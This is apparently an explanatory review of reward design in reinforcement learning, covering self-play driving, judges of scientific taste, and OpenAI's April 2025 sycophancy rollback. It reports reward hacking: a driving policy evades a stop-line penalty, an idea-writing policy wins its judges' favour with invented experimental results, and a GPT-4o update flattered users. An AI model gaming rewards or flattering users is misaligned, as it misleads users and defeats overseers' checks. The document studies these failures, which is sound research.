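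Another 15 of the combined policy's failures had more to do with the simulator. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so a policy that braked where the human driver had not could be hit from behind by a car that would have slowed in reality. Only 6 of the imitation policy's failures were of this kind. If the same proportions held across the hardest segments, excluding these cases would reduce the failure rates to about 1.6% for the combined policy and 3.6% for the imitation policy, a bigger gap than in the headline result. Some of these cases may still be the policy's fault, because stopping for no reason also causes accidents on real roads.

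*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the replay problem by training a model to predict how other road users will respond to the car's plan. A camera-based policy then practises against these predictions. This makes the traffic more realistic, but the policy can exploit the model's errors. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that other drivers will always brake, the policy can learn to push in front of them.

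PerlAD's reward also uses human driving directly, by subtracting more points the farther the policy is from where the recorded driver went. The team added this term because the labels in the recordings weren't detailed enough to write rules for everything a good driver does, such as slowing down at a stop sign. The reward also subtracts 50 points for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for hitting a vehicle or crossing a double solid line, and 10 for hitting a traffic cone or crossing a single solid line. Completing the planned path earns at most 1 point.

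The distance term works like a reference answer and has the same weakness when there is more than one good way to drive. If the recorded driver overtook a bus, a policy that waits behind it loses points. Knox and colleagues would class this as reward shaping, since it describes how to drive and not what the drive should achieve. But PerlAD probably could not have followed their advice, because the data did not show whether a car had stopped properly.

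The fixed penalties also have odd implications. If each applies once, the penalty for crossing a double line is 30 points, while a 50% chance of hitting a pedestrian carries an average penalty of 25. A policy that maximised only these terms would risk hitting the pedestrian rather than cross the line. This choice seldom arises in PerlAD, because imitation mainly determines the car's path and reinforcement learning mainly its speed. The system scored 10.29% higher than the previous best camera-based reinforcement learning method on Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark. Imitation apparently allows training to succeed with weights that few people would endorse as a statement of values.

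### Learning to drive without human examples

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy through self-play, using no recorded human driving. A single policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulator and learns from all of their experiences. The reward included points for reaching destinations and for staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. It subtracted points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or changing acceleration too sharply.

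The simulator, Gigaflow, could simulate 7.2 million km of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days. The team put the cost at under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the whole run, which is too little to pay for human raters or model judges to score that much driving.

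Long drives were also easier to learn from than they would have been with a single reward for the whole episode. Penalties arrived at the moment of the mistake, and the team used Proximal Policy Optimization, in which a second model estimates how much reward is still to come. Training could therefore identify the moments when the policy did better or worse than expected. Most driving is uneventful, and the team discarded up to 80% of the recorded moments because their advantage, the difference between the actual and expected result, was close to zero.

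The team gave each simulated road user a random set of reward weights, rather than one fixed set for all, and supplied those weights to the policy as input. Some cars drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No road user could see another's weights, so the policy had to cope with all of these drivers. Training produced a single policy that can drive in many styles, depending on the weights it receives. The developer can therefore compare driving styles after training instead of settling on weights beforehand, but somebody still has to choose a style before the car is deployed.

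Apple's policy beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses scenes from Waymo's recordings. It did so without training on any of these benchmarks, against systems that other teams had trained or designed for each one. It collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The team reviewed all 187 and judged only five collisions avoidable. In nearly all the others, a vehicle controlled by the benchmark caused the crash or the scenario began with a collision already under way. These are the team's own judgements, but it published videos of the incidents.

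These are impressive results for a policy that had never seen a human drive, but they are close to the limit of what the benchmark can measure. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports collisions in 0.61% of Waymax scenarios for the recorded human drives, compared with 0.43% for Apple's policy. Much of the human figure must be noise in the recordings or the simulation, so the test can't show that the policy is safer than the recorded drivers. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios also last only 8 to 14 seconds, too short to test much of a journey.

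In a longer test, the policy travelled an average of 3 million km between incidents, more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States. But every other vehicle in the test ran the same policy, with weights that put safety first, and the team had reduced the random disturbances used in training. The result is a good measure of how well copies of the policy cooperate with each other. The policy also scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, above several models trained on recordings of human driving, so its behaviour has something in common with people's.

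Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that all this happened in simulation and that they mostly left out perception. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, with some noise and some objects hidden, and did not have to interpret camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a simulator that produces images quickly enough for self-play. The images are deliberately abstract, on the theory that a policy can learn to plan without photographic detail. Handling rain on a lens or a pedestrian half-hidden by glare would still need separate work.

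Even the exact part of the reward took people a long time to make reliable, although a collision check takes little enough compute to run a trillion times. As real driving errors became rare, software errors accounted for most of the remaining collisions and road departures. The map files contained gaps between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, and a car that touched one counted as having left the road. The team added a tolerance of 15 cm, then repeatedly trained new policies and watched videos of their crashes to find similar faults.

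### Where self-play goes wrong

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried a similar approach on a detailed map of their city, where they hope eventually to use the policy in a real car. They had far less computing power than Apple, and the results were much worse:

| | Apple's policy | Best Tartu policy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 6 million parameters | 0.64 million |
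| Simulated driving experience | about 9,500 years | 57 years |
| CARLA driving score, standard test routes | 93 | 29 |
| Waymax scenarios with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% |

To explain the lower scores, the researchers inspected 110 cases in which the policy broke CARLA's red-light rule. About 84% seem to come from a difference between that rule and the one used in training. In training, the policy lost points if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red.

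In the other 16%, the policy exploited a gap in its reward. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. This is reward hacking with a verifier that never makes a mistake about the event it checks. The fault was in penalising only the crossing of the stop line, and the researchers suggest an additional penalty for driving through an intersection during a red light. Sisask and colleagues could not explain why Apple's policy almost never broke the rule in CARLA, since they believe its red-light reward was very similar.

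Giving way was harder to fix. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the researchers gave no penalty for crossing either kind of line. They hoped the policy would learn to give way to avoid collisions. To test this, they set up 63 situations in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if both kept going. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the researchers removed the stop lines from the policy's input, the outcome changed in only one case.

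Both cars were running the same policy, so any convention that avoided a crash was good enough. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait, so a policy that relies on copies of itself to be flexible could be dangerous there. The policy would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only collisions. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the general risk that policies trained only to maximise a reward will behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

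The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped in 39% of cases when someone was waiting at a crossing. When someone was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The reward did not cover courtesy to pedestrians. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so the policy could not learn how a real person might react to a car that doesn't slow down.

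More training might reduce some of these failures, and the researchers suggest larger models and longer runs as one way forward. But self-play doesn't push a policy towards a human convention if another works equally well among its copies. The researchers propose a penalty for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross, which a program could check. They have not found a general rule that a program could use to tell whether a car has given way at a stop line. A car may slow down because it is giving way, because it is about to turn, or because the other driver has already hesitated.

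This is the kind of behaviour for which human examples seem most useful. SPACeR takes a model trained on a large amount of human driving and uses it to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used much less, as little as half an hour of recorded driving. The table gives the rate of collisions for which their policy was at fault, among cars controlled by a simple rule-based model:

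| Number of maps used in self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | – | – |

Half an hour of recorded human driving reduced collisions considerably, but surprisingly, three hours helped less. Variety in the maps mattered much more. The comparison with human data covers only policies that still crashed very often, so it doesn't show how much a few recordings would improve a good policy. Collision rates are also a poor measure of the main benefit hoped for from human data, that the car drives the way other people expect.

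The earlier self-play study *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) found that policies trained at scale consistently stayed on the road, avoided collisions and reached their targets. Together with Apple's results, this is good evidence that a simple reward is enough to teach the parts of driving that a simulator can check. The Tartu tests suggest that a policy that learns those parts does not automatically learn the rest.

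### Which problems come from the reward

Some of these difficulties are problems with the reward and would remain even if the simulator were a perfect copy of the world. A policy could still drive round the end of a stop line, though preventing this needs only a better check. The policy would also have no reason to respect priority among its copies, and fixing that probably requires human examples or ratings. Someone would still have to choose how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

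Other failures would remain even with a perfect reward. Replayed cars that could not brake hit the car driven by Waymo's policy. The Tartu policies at first made no meaningful progress in CARLA because the simulated car responded to steering and acceleration differently from the one they had trained with. Sisask and colleagues solved this by randomly varying the response during training, without changing the reward. A perfect reward would not fix missing camera noise or unrealistic pedestrians either.

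Researchers accept these imperfections because exploration on real roads is dangerous. In one of Apple's tests, several lanes of traffic had to merge past an obstruction. After 100 million steps of training, the policy's cars still left their lanes and crashed. They merged reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km of driving. Collecting that experience on public roads would be unacceptable, however well designed the reward. Starting from imitation reduces early crashes, but researchers still need to find out what happens when the policy tries something new.

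Crashes are rare, so it takes a long time to find out on the road whether training has worked. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes no more often than the American average of once per 829,000 km, a fleet would have to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash. One car averaging 40 km/h would need about seven years of continuous driving. Gigaflow can simulate that distance in about 20 minutes, but the result applies only to its simulated traffic. If the policy changes, the count on the road has to start again.

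Developers who test on public roads therefore also track events that happen more often than crashes. When Knox and colleagues wrote, California required companies to report how far their cars drove between disengagements, the occasions when the automated system switched off or a safety driver took over. This measure depends partly on the safety driver's judgement. A nervous driver intervenes early, which makes the car look worse on this measure but prevents collisions that would have counted against it on another. A policy rewarded for avoiding disengagements would therefore learn partly to avoid making safety drivers nervous. It is also hard to tell from the reported distance how difficult the roads were or what would have happened without the intervention.

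## Scientific judgement: citations, reviewers and results as rewards

It can take years to find out whether a research idea works, and many ideas are never tested because nobody has time. Scientists therefore have to judge in advance which questions are worth asking and which ideas will work, and afterwards whether a result is sound. Researchers often call this ability taste. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that taste is becoming the bottleneck in science, because language models can now produce plausible ideas and manuscripts faster than people can decide which ones deserve attention.

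### The available signals

A developer who wants to reward good scientific judgement has four main signals to choose from:

| Signal | When it arrives | Main source of noise | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of a proposal | Hours or days | Experts disagree | Towards ideas that sound promising |
| Peer review and choice of journal | Months | Reviewers disagree | Towards incremental work and established approaches |
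| Citations | Years | Luck and timing | Towards popular subjects, prestigious journals and well-connected authors |
| Result of carrying out the study | Weeks to years | Skill and luck of whoever does the work | Towards ideas that somebody chose to test |

None of these covers all three judgements. Citations show that other researchers found a paper worth mentioning, but the paper may still be wrong. An experiment can show that an idea works without showing that the question was worth asking.

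Decades of papers already have citations and a place in a journal, so a developer can train a judge to predict these outcomes and then use it to score new ideas without waiting for either. Training the judge is an ordinary task with an exact reward, because a program can look up the right answer. The uncertainty comes later, when the developer uses the judge's prediction as a proxy for the quality of an untested idea.

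The noise is harder to avoid. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers of the same manuscript had an average kappa of 0.17. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 being the level expected by chance and 1 being perfect agreement. If two reviewers each accept a quarter of all papers, a kappa of 0.17 means they disagree on about 31% of papers, compared with 37.5% if both decided at random. When one accepts a paper, there is only a 38% chance that the other does too.

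Model reviewers would be cheaper, but they have their own biases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a comparison of language-model and expert reviews in which the models focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. A policy trained on such reviews could learn to propose safe, well-specified studies that add little to what is already known.

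### A judge that predicts citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as their signal. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints posted up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, so neither had an advantage from its age or the size of its field. One had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count, so papers with 100 and 80 citations could not form a pair. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs.

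The team used GRPO to train language models as judges. Each judge read the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasoned about them and predicted which one had more citations. It received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise.

Most of the citation tests used wider gaps, typically at least 32 citations and half the larger count. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted an answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. A Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters obtained these results:

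| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations of biology preprints from another site | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

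Some of what the judge learned carried over between fields. A version trained only on computer science papers improved in accuracy from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. Accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from the last four months of 2025, after the underlying model was released, so memorization cannot explain the gains.

Tong and colleagues also tested the judges on pairs of papers by the same computer scientist and pairs on very similar topics. Training still improved them by 8 to 12 points, so they had learned more than which research groups and broad subjects attract citations.

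These results are good evidence that a model can learn to predict future citations from titles and abstracts. But leading models can already do much of this without special training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test, 1.1 points below the trained judge, and with 1,000 pairs a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Whether predicting citations is taste

Tong and colleagues define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by expected citations. They defend this by citing the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are such a verdict, since most come from people who work in the field. Tong and colleagues' judge could also predict reviewers' scores, which helps their case because reviewers score a paper before it has had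 much time to collect citations.

Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are unavailable to anyone deciding whether to pursue an idea. The judge's success at predicting online attention also makes the results harder to interpret. It may have learned to recognise good work or just what is popular, and either ability would help it predict both citations and news coverage.

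The tests provide little evidence about long-term impact. The researchers counted citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest had been out for less than 19 months. Papers that the field ignores at first and values later count as failures in such data, although recognising them early is arguably the most useful thing a scientist with taste can do. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

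The wide gaps also make the judge look more useful than it would be in training. For the conference scores, the team compared papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings, with a median difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A policy's eight ideas for following up the same paper are likely to be much more alike, and GRPO depends on ranking those ideas correctly.

### Training a policy to propose ideas

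Tong and colleagues next used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train policies that propose research ideas. The policy read the title and abstract of one of 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025 and wrote eight possible follow-ups, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared every pair of follow-ups, and each follow-up's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

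The team evaluated the policies by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which of two ideas would receive more citations. The larger policy's ideas won the vote over those of the same model before training for 81.5% of the test papers from the same months and 83.0% of papers from later in the year. The policy's average win rate against the three voting models' own ideas rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

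This result is less impressive in light of a second experiment, in which the team trained the larger policy with a judge that had never learned from citations. The policy still beat its earlier version on 73.0% and 70.5% of the test papers. Most of the gain over the 50% expected from no improvement therefore came without citation training, and training the judge on the 720,341 pairs added about 9 to 12 points.

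Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The voting models also answered the same question as the training judge, so they may share its weaknesses. Their majority vote was right 84.4% of the time on pairs of real papers, but Liu and colleagues found that a trained policy can mislead even judges that played no part in its training.

This policy can mislead its judges because it can claim any result without running an experiment. The abstract of a real paper normally reports results that were actually obtained, so a judge trained on real papers would reasonably predict more citations for stronger results. The policy was told to write its abstract as if for an ordinary paper. In one published example, the abstracts from before and after training both report that the proposed method succeeded in experiments, although no experiments had taken place. The model judges compared whole abstracts, so their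 votes cannot be used to distinguish better ideas from bolder claims.

### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong and colleagues used the decisions of journals instead of citations. Experts sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the findings, the authors and the journal. The team then trained models to name the tier from the pitch, mostly by imitation learning on about 2,100 to 5,600 labelled pitches in each field.

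All the test articles appeared after June 2025. The best model identified the right tier for 85.5% of pitches in psychology, 69.5% in economics and 55.0% in public administration, where guessing would score 25%. In management, the team also tested 174 junior researchers and 48 experts, all of them journal editors or members of editorial boards:

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
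|---|---|
| Eleven leading models, on average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning | 40.3% |
| Qwen3 4B trained by imitation | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out pitches on which the vote was tied, which for the experts was 31 of 120.

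The trained model's lead over the experts doesn't show that it has better taste. It was trained on 4,479 pitches labelled by tier, all from the same set of journals as the test, while the experts relied on general experience. Subject matter can also reveal the tier. The lowest tier includes specialised journals and some that belong mainly to another field, and the journals listed under sociology include several on tourism and hospitality. A model could learn to give pitches about hotels a low grade without assessing the idea. The team flagged such journals for separate checks.

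Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would do better than chance if surface cues were enough. But an untrained model hasn't learned which cues go with which tier, so its failure to beat chance doesn't rule out that trained models rely on them. A test with shorter pitches gave mixed results. The accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while that of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

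The leading models also did poorly partly because of how the team asked the question. Six of the eleven never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 placed 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When the researchers instead asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and an untrained GPT-4.1 76.0%, compared with 84.3% for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The untrained models could evidently judge which idea was better reasonably well, but could not identify the boundaries between tiers.

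The experts had a similar difficulty. Their kappa was 0.047, so two experts choosing among four equally common tiers would pick the same one about 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed more on the order of the pitches, scoring 0.307 on a measure that counts near misses as partial agreement. Comparisons should therefore give GRPO a better reward than grades for research ideas too.

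Reinforcement learning with written reasoning did much worse than imitation here. Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is tacit, so putting it into words interferes with judgement. Reinforcement learning may also have done worse because it gets less information from each example. A label always identifies which of the four tiers is right, which is worth two bits. A right-or-wrong reward shows only whether the model's guess was right, which is worth at most 0.81 bits when a quarter of guesses succeed. With two options this disadvantage disappears, because a wrong guess also reveals the right answer. Tong and colleagues, who had two options and about 160 times as many examples, successfully trained judges using reinforcement learning with written reasoning.

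Journal decisions also have a bias that more data would not remove. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms. Journals' standards also change over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 put too many pitches in the top tier. It was right on 46.7% of the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on newer articles. The team proposes using the models to sort submissions and having people review the uncertain cases. On the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average.

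### The taste of one researcher

If experts disagree this much, a developer could try to learn the preferences of one person instead of a whole field. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models write one idea for each. Two PhD researchers and three other language models each rated all 2,000 ideas. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and tested how often it put two ideas in the same order as one of the PhD researchers had:

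| Ratings used to train the reward model | Matches researcher 1 | Matches researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Reward models predicted a researcher's preferences best when trained on that researcher's own ratings, but only by 2 to 5 points over those trained on the other researcher's. Most of the taste that the reward models could learn was therefore common to both researchers. Reward models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, and training on Claude Haiku's ratings predicted the second researcher's preferences less accurately than chance. The comparison is not quite fair, because the reward models trained on language models' ratings were also given a literature review, while those trained on people's ratings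 were not.

The team then used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. To keep the policy from earning reward through style, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it. A quality judge deducted points for unsupported claims, repackaged ideas, impractical plans, unimportant questions and incoherent designs. The team also instructed the policy to present expected results as hypothetical, to keep it from earning reward with invented findings.

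The first researcher preferred their own policy's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second did so in 17 of 30. The combined rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 71%, so the policies may be no better than GPT-4.1 at producing ideas these two researchers like. With each of the three language models as judge, the policy trained on that model's ratings won 57% to 68% of comparisons.

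Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward from the policy trained for GPT-5.6 Terra and had Terra compare the results. Terra chose the complete version over one without the quality judge in 69 of 76 cases, and over one without the personal reward model in 51 of 76. Ordinary quality checks therefore contributed more than personal taste, at least by Terra's judgements. The result fits earlier evidence that a policy will over-optimise a learned reward if nothing restrains it. Gu and colleagues point out that somebody would have to carry out the ideas to find out whether they have any scientific value.

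### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested research ideas by having people carry them out. In an earlier study, they had collected ideas for research on prompting language models, some from experts and some from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers who did not know where each idea came from rated the system's ideas as more novel. For the new study, they randomly assigned 19 of the experts' ideas and 24 of the system's ideas to 43 experienced researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

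The table gives average ratings out of ten. "Before" refers to the written idea and "after" to the finished project:

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Stricter reviewing of finished papers cannot explain this, because it would have lowered both groups' scores alike. The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker, because the differences after the experiments were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

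The reviewers' comments suggest why the first ratings were too high. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work, and one gave a favourable opinion "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons, high computing requirements and unsuitable measures, which reviewers of the written ideas had rarely considered.

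One of the model's ideas was to have a language model play roles from different cultures. The proposal included an evaluation by native speakers and cultural experts, which one reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this replacement in six of the projects based on the model's ideas and in none of those based on human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the gap.

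The study covers only one narrow kind of research, and newer models may propose better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But its finding about ratings doesn't depend on how good the ideas were. Experts in the field systematically overrated one kind of proposal, even before any policy had trained on their ratings.

### What this means for rewards given in advance

Si and colleagues also measured how well the ratings of an idea predicted the ratings of the finished project. Among the model's ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement. If ratings follow a bell curve, the highest-rated of eight ideas is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. At these correlations, a developer who picked the idea rated most effective would on average get a project about a quarter of a standard deviation more effective than the mean,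 while picking the idea rated most exciting would lead to a project almost half a standard deviation less exciting than the mean.

These figures are very uncertain. With 24 ideas, the 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation runs from about −0.48 to +0.32, and disagreement between reviewers would make the measured correlation lower than the underlying one. Early ratings might therefore contain some useful information about results, but the study gives no reason to think they contain much.

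Noise alone might only slow training, but the ratings were also biased towards the kind of ideas a model writes. A reward based on them would have favoured the model's ideas over the human ones by 0.8 points overall, although the model's finished projects scored 0.6 points lower. A policy trained on this reward could learn to promise ambitious evaluations and large effects, which are easy to promise.

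A judge trained on citations or journal tiers has a related weakness, because its examples come from papers, which mostly report work that turned out well enough to write up. Few of the examples are ideas that researchers tried and abandoned, so the judge has little chance to learn how plausible ideas that fail differ from ideas that succeed. It is therefore better suited to choosing between two ideas that would both work than to predicting whether either will.

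Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the results of past experiments, so that the models at least predict the right thing. There is some evidence that this is possible. Gong and colleagues describe BrainGPT, a model trained further on the neuroscience literature, which predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than neuroscientists did. But predicting the result of a well-specified study is easier than choosing which study to do, and a policy could still learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

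### Using the results themselves

The alternative is to carry out every idea and reward the result. With human researchers, this is far too expensive. The policy that Tong and colleagues trained wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 papers, or 32,000 ideas. Projects in the study by Si and colleagues took 103 hours on average, so carrying out all these ideas would take about 1,600 working years. It would cost about $85 million at the rates they paid, $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, excluding computing costs. Si and colleagues hoped that coding agents could eventually do this work, but in 2025 they considered the agents too unreliable for open-ended research.

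The difficulty largely disappears where a computer can test an idea in minutes. Gong and colleagues observe that AI has advanced fastest in sciences where each candidate can be checked, for example protein structures against experimental data, proofs with a formal system or code with a set of tests. Si and colleagues give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly propose programs and build on the ones that perform best. It has found more efficient ways to multiply matrices and better solutions to open mathematical problems. The system could try every proposal, so nobody had to predict which ones were promising.

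People still had to decide that faster matrix multiplication was worth having. They also fixed the measure of success in advance, which is much harder in open-ended research. In the projects that Si and colleagues commissioned, choosing measures and comparison methods was part of the research, and reviewers criticised one project for comparing its method only with the simplest alternatives. A policy rewarded for outperforming comparison methods it chose itself would learn to choose weak ones. Even with results as the reward, somebody would have to judge whether each experiment was a fair test.

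## What released models show: flattery, and carry-over from checkable tasks

Most of the experiments so far used small models and short training runs. Companies train their released models on a much larger scale, with many kinds of reward at once, and seldom explain how. OpenAI made a partial exception in spring 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

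### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

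OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the honest answer. If user feedback makes up 20% of the combined score, the answers tie at 0.58. At 30%, the flattering answer leads 0.62 to 0.57, although the primary signal still ranks the two correctly.

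OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, direct comparisons and how much people use the model. The trial was therefore a poor way to find out whether users' approval was misleading, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to get.

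Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The incident resembles the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which training raised human approval but not correctness. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not report a training run without the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

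The two accounts also differ slightly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of training and blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, the company said the update had added the thumbs reward. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way.

The incident shows that an update can do well in tests and a user trial and still have a serious fault that becomes obvious within days of release. It cannot show how often this happens, because companies rarely publish such accounts of updates that go well.

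OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and users can stay satisfied for years with advice that was bad for them.

### Toner's two questions

Developers would have less need for such signals if models that learn to solve checkable problems also became better at everything else. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, divided this hope into two questions:

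- Beyond mathematics and coding, where else can a computer automatically grade answers to hard problems?
- How much will improvement on automatically graded tasks spill over into other tasks?

Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued that AI can keep advancing rapidly only if developers can grade many more kinds of work, and so train on them directly, or if gains from checkable tasks carry over widely enough to make that unnecessary.

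She also distinguished tasks that are easy to check from tasks that have a definite answer. Whether a series of reactions will produce a particular chemical has a definite answer, but finding out takes laboratory work. A poem that must meet a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, but a program can check many such constraints at once.

Her own guess was that developers would find ways to grade some new fields automatically, though these would cover only a small part of what people want AI to do. Training on them would teach general skills, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or breaking a problem into smaller parts. A model with those skills would then need only a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples in many other fields.

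Developers have since made progress on automatic grading. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a training collection of 403 office tasks involving spreadsheets, slides, calendars, files and web browsers. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 rounds of using software. After each attempt, a program checks the final state of the files and services against several criteria, and the policy gets partial credit for meeting some of them. This kind of program can check whether a meeting is in the right calendar, but not whether holding the meeting was a good decision.

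Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* applies a similar approach to testing, with 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. Evidently, people can turn a good deal of professional work into checkable tasks. The best system on the leaderboard passes 45.9% of the 122 tasks.

### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

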